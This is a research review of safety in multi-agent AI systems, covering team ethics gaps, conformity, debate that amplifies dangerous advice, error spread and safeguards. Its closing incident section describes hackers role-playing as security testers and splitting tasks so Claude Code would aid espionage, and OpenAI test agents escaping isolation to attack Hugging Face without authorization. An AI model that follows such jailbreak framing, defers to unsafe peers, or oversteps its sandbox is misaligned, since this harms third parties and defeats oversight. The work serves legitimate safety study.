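| Tasks | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting (10 tasks) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between the single agent and the team almost closed on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Claude Sonnet 4's gaps were similar to Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both settings, and GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to send properly formatted emails.

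Refusals explain part of the difference between single agents and teams. When a single agent refuses, there is no proposal, but when a team member refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Still, refusals account for only about 22% of Opus 4.1's ethics gap on the consulting tasks. On the original scale of 1 to 7, the gap was 2.92 points overall and 2.27 among proposals that did what the client asked. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who wrote them also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents. Only one person rated each proposal, so the size of that gap is less certain than its direction.

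Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and blame both the division of labor and the discussion. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them and ignored emails from the agents who objected. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal anyway. This looks like a domino effect, though the paper doesn't report how often it happened.

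Another example from the news task may be an ordinary mistake. The team promised in its documentation to limit misinformation, but its code ranked the most suspect articles highest, and 88% of its recommendations were false stories, compared with 20% for a single agent. The same formula would have made sense for a list of articles to fact-check, so one agent may have misunderstood the ranking's purpose.

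### A team that can't talk

The consulting teams both divided the work and discussed it, so their results can't show which lowered the ethics scores. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separates the two effects. The researchers gave a version of the sepsis task to a project manager and eight coders who shared files but couldn't message each other. They then added ways to communicate and measured the change.

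The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches. The instructions set two goals, a safety score of at least 95% and an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program can meet both. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program must catch at least 27 cases to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

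When the agents exchanged no messages, the team built on Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, scored about 59 percentage points below the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Dividing the work was therefore enough to produce a very large gap with some models. The sepsis gap had nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had large gaps here, although the teams in the two studies were set up differently. Stronger models did not do worse on every task, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on another one.

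On this task, discussion between agents was at worst ineffective. Adding a group chat closed part of the gap for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, two of the strongest models. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. A coder working on one module may never run the complete program and so never find out that the program misses patients. Some agents that did find out treated the problem as another agent's job. When one coder was explicitly responsible for the safety of the whole system, and the manager had written down what safety required, the teams' results returned to the range of single agents' results. This supports the explanation, because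 the change gave one agent the responsibility for the whole system that a single agent has from the start.

### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

Discussion can also change agents' judgments when there is no work to divide. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit others. Each model answered alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds with instructions to work towards a shared judgment.

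Groups of models rated the harm as more acceptable than models working alone did. Across all the dilemmas, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4. It had no significant effect on impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts a danger towards one person. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing somebody to their death to save five others, it multiplied the odds by about 1.8. At that ratio, a model with a 50% chance of giving at least a certain rating alone would have about a 64% chance in a group. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, where discussion multiplied the odds by about 5, and smallest for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three.

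Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation for the models' shift. GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so brought the best outcome. The researchers also used a questionnaire that separates equal concern for everyone from willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. According to the paper's text, the groups became more impartial, but the table, as labeled, shows less impartiality in three models and more willingness to harm in five. Plus and minus signs elsewhere in the paper seem to be reversed, so the table may be mislabeled. Either way, the explanation is less certain than the shift.

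The groups also got six rounds to reconsider, which the models working alone didn't get, so some of the shift might come from answering repeatedly and not from hearing another agent. A model that finds a sacrifice acceptable isn't necessarily less safe, because many philosophers would agree with it, and rating a dilemma is very different from carrying out a harmful request.

### When a population gets stuck

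Agents in a discussion hear arguments and see how many others hold each view. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the numbers alone in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They simulated populations of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from open or closed borders to pizza or pasta. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which opinion each of the others supported and picked one for itself. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory, even of their own previous choice.

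Let m be the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It is 0 when the population is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports A. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent picks A fits the curve

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its built-in leaning, which is positive if it favors A. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split. When 95% of them support B, it picks A only 6% of the time.

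A population can get stuck on the opinion it would not otherwise favor if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. If h = 0.2 and 95% of the population supports B at the start, support for B settles at about 94% and can stay there for a very long time, although the same population would have moved to A from an even split. If h = 0.4, the population drifts to A even when it starts with 95% support for B. The same equations describe a magnet that keeps pointing against a weak outside field.

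By this test, the share of opinion pairs that could trap a model was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting populations on the disfavored side, and it correctly predicted which ones would stay there. They also added agents that never changed their minds. On a question about how to classify gender, 35 such agents changed the opinion of a population of 50 Gemma agents, which kept the new opinion after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

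The paper calls a stuck population "misaligned", but this only means that it holds the opposite of its usual preference, which is harmless when the choice is between pizza and pasta. None of the pairs was a choice between refusing a harmful request and carrying it out. Models may lean much more strongly towards refusal than towards most political opinions, which would make them harder for a majority to move. The agents also had no earlier position to defend, which probably made them easier to sway than agents in a real discussion.

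### Good and bad company

An early experiment suggested that careful agents influence harmful ones more than the reverse. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, gave pairs of agents 100 opening messages that people had used to provoke harmful answers. They instructed some agents to be careful and others to be harmful. Each agent answered, read its partner's answer and revised its own twice. A classifier then scored the answers' toxicity from 0 to 1.

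| Agent | Partner | First answer | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Llama 2 | none | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Harmful Llama 2 | careful Llama 2 | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Careful Llama 2 | harmful Llama 2 | 0.279 | 0.358 |
| Harmful GPT-3 | neutral GPT-3 | 0.672 | 0.826 |
| Neutral GPT-3 | harmful GPT-3 | 0.198 | 0.671 |

In the Llama pair, the harmful agent's score fell by 0.19 and the careful agent's rose by only 0.08. But a harmful agent that revised its answers without a partner also improved by 0.09, so the careful partner's influence accounted for only about 0.10, little more than the 0.08 effect in the other direction. A second scoring tool, Perspective API, showed almost no sign of the careful agent getting worse, but it had performed much worse than the classifier on labeled test data. In the GPT-3 pair, which had no careful member, both agents got worse, an exception that Chern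 and colleagues acknowledge.

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) also found benefits from discussion. Several agents answered harmful prompts and criticized each other's answers, which reduced unsafe answers by up to 17.7% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The reduction exceeded 23.5% when feedback from a separate evaluator was stored and reused in later debates, though the extra gain came partly from the evaluator. Agents often didn't criticize each other unless another agent challenged them to, so Asad and colleagues tried adding an agent whose only job was to ask questions.

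By 2025, other researchers had reported that debate systems could be more vulnerable to harmful requests than single models. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They wrote 100 questions with a fixed set of search results that included both safe and dangerous advice. Agents debated each question, and another model, the arbiter, made the final decision. The researchers varied only the social make-up of the debate. The table gives the share of decisions that adopted the dangerous advice when the DeepSeek chat model was used for every role.

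| Debate | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of equal standing, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the dangerous advice | 1% | 0% |
| A majority argues for it | 68% | 100% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for it | 14% | 86% |
| Its supporters sound certain, the others hesitant | 33% | 100% |

A single model without a debate never adopted the dangerous advice. Results were similar with GPT-4o and two Qwen models, where unsafe majorities raised adoption by 77 to 100 percentage points. Debate did a great deal of harm, but only when the safe side was less represented than the unsafe side. This fits the results for pairs of agents, where a careful partner helped but a neutral one was swayed by the other agent.

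The experiment shows that a model reading a lopsided debate can get a judgment wrong that it would have made correctly from the evidence. It doesn't show that the agents converted each other, because the researchers instructed some of them to argue for the dangerous advice and the arbiter made the decision. Models have the same weakness on questions of fact. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers who agree on a wrong answer sway models more than peers who agree on the right one, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that a weak debater can make a strong one perform worse.

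### Numbers, roles and incentives

Adding more agents to a group seems to have little effect by itself. Groups of two and three shifted about equally on the moral dilemmas, and balanced debates stayed safe with either three or five agents. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that team size and structure had only small effects. In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents all had ethics scores of roughly 0.75 to 0.85, compared with about 0.95 for one agent. Most of the drop came with the second agent, as expected if dividing work or responsibility causes it. The ethics scores of Opus 4.5 teams, however, kept falling as the teams grew.

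Incentives had a clearer effect. In some of the 90 consulting teams, some agents had instructions to ignore ethics. Teams with a larger share of these agents had lower ethics scores and higher business scores, and even a few such agents lowered the ethics score. The lower ethics scores don't prove a domino effect, because these agents also put their own unethical ideas into the shared proposal.

Rank also affects how agents behave. Tian and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of the order in which ChatDev's agents worked. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) tested rank in two-agent conversations where one agent asked the other for something unsafe. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. Together with the effect of senior titles in the debates, this is good evidence that models defer to rank even when it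 has no bearing on whether a request is safe.

The danger from a corrupted agent depends on its standing in the group and on how many others push the same view. In the debates, one corrupted agent in five had no effect when it had no special standing, but it usually prevailed when it had a senior title. In the conformity experiments, it generally took many stubborn agents to change a population's opinion, though for some pairs of opinions fewer than 10% were enough.

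Discussion did not consistently make agents safer or more harmful in these comparisons. It can restrain agents when most of them start from a sound position, and it can lead them toward harm when the majority, the senior agent or the most confident speaker favors it. The evidence that dividing work can make a team less safe is stronger, because the effect appeared even in teams that couldn't talk, but it still depends heavily on the model and the task.

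Most of these experiments used models that are no longer the strongest. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with a scripted teammate that repeatedly pushed for an unsafe shortcut. Five flagship models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, passed at least 93% of these tests, while two open-weight models passed fewer than 60%. Unsafe approvals were more common in larger teams, where several teammates applied pressure. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents also showed some independence and usually checked a peer's claims before acting on them.

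The flagship models did worse when the team needed something done that was no agent's job, taking it on 54% to 87% of the time. The sepsis teams failed in a similar way, with coders overlooking missed patients because the complete program was not their responsibility. With the strongest current models, a harmful result may be more likely to occur because no agent takes responsibility for preventing it than because one agent persuades the others to accept it.

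## Models and measurements of how errors spread between agents

Ordinary mistakes can add up and ruin a job even when no one makes a harmful request and no agent persuades another to do something wrong. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This calculation doesn't include errors spreading between steps, because each step has the same 5% chance of failing whatever happened earlier. A single agent doing all ten steps at the same reliability would fail just as often.

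*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple upper bound on this accumulation. If n agents do independent parts of a job, the chance that the job fails is at most n times the chance that one part fails. In the ten-step example, where each step fails 5% of the time, the bound is 50% and the actual chance of failure is 40%. A central agent that catches half the errors would lower the failure rate to 2.5% for each step and about 22% for the whole job.

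A later agent amplifies an earlier mistake by treating it as fact and building on it. This makes further errors more likely, and agents that repeat the mistake can seem to confirm it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents forecasting a prediction market. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

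Recent models still seem prone to accepting other agents' claims without checking them. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents sometimes reran a calculation, but none went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent, whose browser tool was off, wrongly reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When other agents accept such a report, none of them tries again. But the agents had private files and credentials, so they often couldn't have opened each other's sources. *The Troy Moment* found that agents usually did check a peer's claims, so whether they check probably depends on the setting.

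### A model borrowed from epidemics

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues model a false claim as an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. (It is unrelated to the β that measured conformity of opinion in the work of De Marzo and colleagues.) The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round. The update rule is

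sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers an agent that already had the claim and kept it, and the second covers an agent that didn't have it and adopted it. The product, taken over every agent j whose messages agent i reads, is the chance that none of them passes the claim to i.

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for decentralized (mesh) systems. Suppose a mesh has four agents and one starts with a mistake.

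| Round | Agent that made the mistake | Each of the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37% | 52% |
| 2 | 96% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 89% |

In the first round, only one agent makes the mistaken claim, so each of the others has a 37% chance of adopting it. In the second round, an agent may read the claim from all three of the others. The model treats these as separate chances to adopt the claim, even though they all come from the same mistake.

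The model also gives a condition for whether a rare error will grow at first. While few agents have the claim, each round roughly multiplies the list of adoption probabilities by a fixed table that records who reads whom. The spectral radius of that table, written ρ, is the factor by which the numbers would eventually grow each round if every agent passed its full value to all its readers. In the four-agent mesh everyone reads three others, so ρ is 3. In a star with one central agent and three workers, a message from the center reaches three agents, but their replies all return to one. Threefold growth therefore takes two rounds, and ρ is √3, or about 1.7. The error grows at first if

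β × ρ > δ

In the mesh, β × ρ is 1.11, far above the recovery rate δ, which is 0.025. The transmission rate β would have to fall below 1% for the error to fade from the start. When agents recover this rarely, almost any system in which messages can travel in a loop meets the condition for an error to spread at first, so meeting it does little to distinguish risky designs from safe ones.

A strictly one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero because a claim can never return to an agent it has already passed. The condition is therefore never met, however easily agents accept one another's claims. But a claim can still reach the last agent, whose output is usually the finished product. In the experiment behind the estimates, a claim that started at one end of a five-agent chain reached 92% of the agents on average.

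In that experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a random, meaningless codeword in systems of five agents. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the codeword exactly. Agents had no reason to doubt a meaningless code, so β measures copying more than belief, and the 76% in the example shouldn't be read as a forecast for real mistakes. The close fit is also weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four points on each curve. The model's predictions were typically off by about 3 to 7 percentage points for the codeword and about 17 for false claims with real content.

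### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the first agent's instructions in six frameworks, each with three or four agents. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, an average of 89% had. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains, to all the workers at once in stars after the central agent had adopted it, and to every agent in meshes within three messages.

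Some of these systems included a reviewer, but it didn't reliably stop the spread. Models give great weight to their standing instructions, and a reviewer without an independent record of where the data were kept may have had nothing to check the notice against.

Agents were better at resisting a bare false claim sent as an ordinary message. It almost never affected the final result, except in one framework's mathematics tasks, where it did so 47% of the time. Versions written to look legitimate usually did affect the result, so how plausible an error looks seems to matter at least as much as the topology. The codeword experiment couldn't show this.

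In a star, it also matters a lot which agent the error starts with. In the two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole system. When the error began with a worker, its average reach was only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. If these are shares of the agents, as in the other tests, they are below the 25% that one agent represents in a team of four, so in many runs even the worker that received the error can't have carried it into its output. The central agent controls what each worker receives from the others, so it can filter out a worker's mistake or broadcast its own. If a developer can add only one check, the central agent's output is a good place for it.

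The evidence on repeated rounds is weaker. Xie and colleagues argue that errors get harder to correct as agents build on them, an effect they call consensus inertia. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps, the system had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. But this measure counts only the work done before the intervention, so it necessarily rises with delay. It shows that a later intervention leaves more work to correct, but it doesn't show that agents resist the correction more strongly. Testing resistance would require giving the same correction at different times and measuring how often the final result was correct.

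### Tracing each claim through the messages

Xie and colleagues built a safeguard to contain such errors without changing the topology. It sits between the agents and reads every message, splitting each one into single claims and comparing them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the safeguard returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the claim and passes on the rest of the message.

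Most of the design choices concern claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The fast mode passes them on with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced mode searches for evidence when such a claim comes from an agent with wide influence, such as one that summarizes the others' work, and the strict mode searches for evidence for every such claim.

The researchers tested the safeguard by planting claims in one chain, one mesh and one star framework. They compared it with three alternatives, in which agents review their own messages, a guard accepts or rejects whole messages, or a control sets which agent may act after which.

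| Safeguard | Result free of the false claim | Result free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Whole-message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control on the order of agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim tracking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
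| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The second column of percentages matters most. The two other safeguards blocked most false claims but rarely left a usable result, because they interrupted the work. Claim tracking did much better, but its strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens as its fast mode for a gain of 5 percentage points.

Blocking false claims was essential to the strict mode. When Xie and colleagues let it identify false claims but not block them, only 3% of the results were free of the claim, about the same as the 2% with no safeguard. This version still used almost 35,000 tokens per run.

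Each mode of the safeguard protects at least 89% of runs on average, which is the figure given in the paper's summary. In the worst combination of framework and claim, the fast mode protected only 58%. A third of the tests used the bare false claim, which agents tend to resist even without the safeguard. Excluding those tests, the averages are about 86% for the fast mode, 90% for the balanced mode and 93% for the strict mode.

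The fitted model gives another reason for caution. In the star framework, the fast mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents reached fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimate of δ was zero, so β × ρ was still greater than δ, which is the researchers' condition for a claim to keep spreading. The claim was spreading more slowly, and a longer job might have given it time to reach the remaining agents. The safeguard also checked claims against facts the researchers had collected themselves. A company with incomplete or outdated records would have less to check against.

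### Chains in which errors shrink

Passing work from one agent to the next can also remove mistakes. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of two or three agents about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They split the answers into claims and scored them against reference facts, with a model as a second judge. Scores ranged from 0 (well supported) to 1 (not supported at all).

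In 250 three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In 250 two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. From one answer to the next, agents corrected 35% of the individual claims tracked, made 19% less wrong, left 21% as wrong as before, made 7% worse and dropped 11%. At the second handoff, they corrected a larger share of claims and made a smaller share worse than at the first.

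Some of the improvement came from the agents writing less. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three answers, and in about 4% of cases an agent distorted or removed a correct claim. A single agent that looked up documents before answering reached an accuracy of 0.815, though its error score was 0.352. A developer who wants complete answers might therefore prefer one agent with good sources to three agents editing one another.

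The main comparison has a flaw. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score could therefore have fallen simply because the later models made fewer unsupported claims. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last, compared with about 0.42 when it answered first. It did better by roughly 0.09 after reading other answers, so a little over half of the fall probably came from the chain. The rest came from having Llama last.

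These results are compatible with the spread of the outdated notice. Models know a good deal about photosynthesis from their training, so the next agent could spot a mistake without looking anything up, but no model could know from its training whether a particular data source had moved. In the epidemic model, δ should be much higher when the receiving agent has its own knowledge of the subject or access to a source that the first agent didn't use. The agents here also had to write a new answer, while an agent that only formats or forwards another agent's work has little reason to question it. The design included planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but the paper gives no results for them.

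### Failure labels and amplification factors

Records of ordinary runs show which failures occur when no one has planted an error. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied 150 such records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the work. Human annotators applied these categories consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The resulting collection has more than 1,600 labeled runs from seven frameworks.

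An error cascade can involve all three groups. A vague role description may cause one agent's mistake, another agent may misread it, and a reviewer may fail to catch it. The labels help a developer decide what to fix, but they don't show how many agents a mistake reached or whether a single agent working alone would have made it. Labeling can also be harder than the high agreement suggests. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that models asked to explain the same failures can disagree about the cause.

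Kim and colleagues compared topologies and reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, so they don't mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. When the researchers compared failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents.

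The average success rates show a similar pattern. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, independent agents 37.0%, and agents under an orchestrator 46.3%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and orchestrated agents about equally often. The teams had at most four agents, so the simple bound for independent parts rules out a ratio of failure rates as high as 17.2.

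The figure of 17.2 also cannot measure errors passing from one agent to another, because the independent agents never exchanged messages. The system joined their outputs without comparing them, so their mistakes stayed in the final answer. After accounting for other features of coordination, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between the amplification factor and success (p = 0.66).

Their breakdown by type of error is more informative about spread. Single agents accumulated numerical errors through rounding and unit conversion at a rate of 21% to 24%. The rate was 18% in systems with an orchestrator or a mesh, where agents checked parts of the calculation. It rose to 26% in a hybrid with both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers, which the researchers attribute to rounding errors passing between agents. Exchanging messages can therefore correct errors or spread them.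 Similarly, the choice of topology raised refusals in some of the experiments by Hagag and colleagues and lowered them in others.

### Suspicion and cooperation in a simulated laboratory

An agent that doubts everything it hears will stop many errors, but it will also cooperate poorly. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemical research facility run by seven agents. After normal work had begun, one agent received a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. The study tested whether the agents would pass the instruction on until one of them had the laboratory's robot carry it out. This is closer to the domino effect than to an innocent mistake, because each agent that passed the instruction on had reason to refuse.

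The researchers gave some agents general safety instructions and others what they call a vaccine, a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each defense had a passive form, which encouraged the agent to refuse, and an active form, which also encouraged it to warn other agents. In a separate test, agents with the same defenses received odd but harmless requests.

| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
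|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented about half of the explosions but made agents reject many harmless requests. The active vaccine did not reduce cooperation, and it beat the instructions on safety by only four or five simulations out of 180, so the two defenses differ mainly in cooperation. The passive vaccine's improvement over no defense is small enough to be due to chance.

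These averages combine very different results from individual models. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion, but it accepted only 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. GPT-3.5 became less safe with either form of instructions, and the experiment doesn't show why. A developer would have to test a defense on the model they use. All five models tested here date from 2024 or earlier.

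Whether an agent accepts odd requests is also an imperfect measure of how well it cooperates, because it could refuse them and still do its normal work well, or accept them and coordinate badly. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the whole team completes its task, as Xie and colleagues did when they counted usable results.

A malicious instruction can also be hard to trace. In the simulations, agents seldom copied it word for word. They rewrote it for the next recipient, sometimes presenting it as a routine change of priorities, so a safeguard that searched for the original wording would have missed most of the later messages.

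## Recorded cases in deployed systems

Two well-documented incidents show that people and agents divide harmful work outside the laboratory. In 2025, hackers split a spying campaign among agents, giving each a narrow part. In 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone found one another and organized an attack that nobody had asked for.

### A spying campaign split among subagents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a few of them.

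The hackers built a system that used Claude as an orchestrator and split each attack into technical tasks for Claude subagents. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate on its own. But the hackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defenses, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Security testers do much the same work as intruders, so the story could have made even an undivided task look acceptable. The case therefore doesn't show how much splitting the tasks helped the hackers.

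It is also unclear whether Claude or the hackers' software split up the attacks. Anthropic describes Claude as dividing them, but says that a larger automated system kept track of them, moved them from phase to phase and combined the results. If Claude did the splitting, at least one instance had enough context to refuse, like the orchestrators that Hagag and colleagues tested. If the software did it, the case is closer to DecompBench, where the tasks were already split when the agents received them.

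Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in and deciding which data to take. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, agents worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore did between about 1% and 14% of the work in these examples, measured by time. The 80% to 90% estimate is only a rough guide, because Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests and didn't define a unit of work.

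The agents often exaggerated their findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. The hackers had to check every claimed result. Without those checks, there could have been an error cascade, in which later agents built on access that the group didn't have. Anthropic doesn't describe any invented result passing from one agent to another.

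The sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection. At its peak, the system sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying the organizations affected. This supports the case for stateful monitoring, although the hackers made the campaign easier to detect by sending so much of their work to one provider.

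### What outsiders could check

Security researchers objected that they had no way to verify Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, said the account contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. He also said that the techniques were all off the shelf. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that without such traces, other organizations can't tell whether the same group attacked them. Dan Tentler, cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

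Anthropic's account already partly answers Beaumont's second point. In it, Anthropic concedes that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but argues that they combined them in a new way. On the first point, Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and affected organizations. That allows some outside checking, but not by the public.

The objections mainly concern novelty and proof, and none contradicts the claim that the hackers split the work among agents. However, Anthropic's account is the only evidence for that claim. The company had some incentive to tell an impressive story, since it recommends Claude for cyber defense, but the story also showed that its safeguards had failed.

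### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate environments and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents weren't supposed to communicate or have open internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software, and some began leaving each other messages on it.

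METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

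OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended, and neither investigation found a person directing them. But OpenAI made the attack possible by connecting the agents to a single software server that didn't keep their activity separate, and by letting some of them work for days. Many of the tasks also appear to have been impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. The models' training contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, but it later found that some had learned during training to improvise other channels. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply.

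OpenAI missed several warnings. In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it, and more agents soon began exchanging notes. An internal team noticed such messages around May 26. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents using the server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The server failed on July 4, and OpenAI replaced it and erased the messages, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognize how significant the communication was. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

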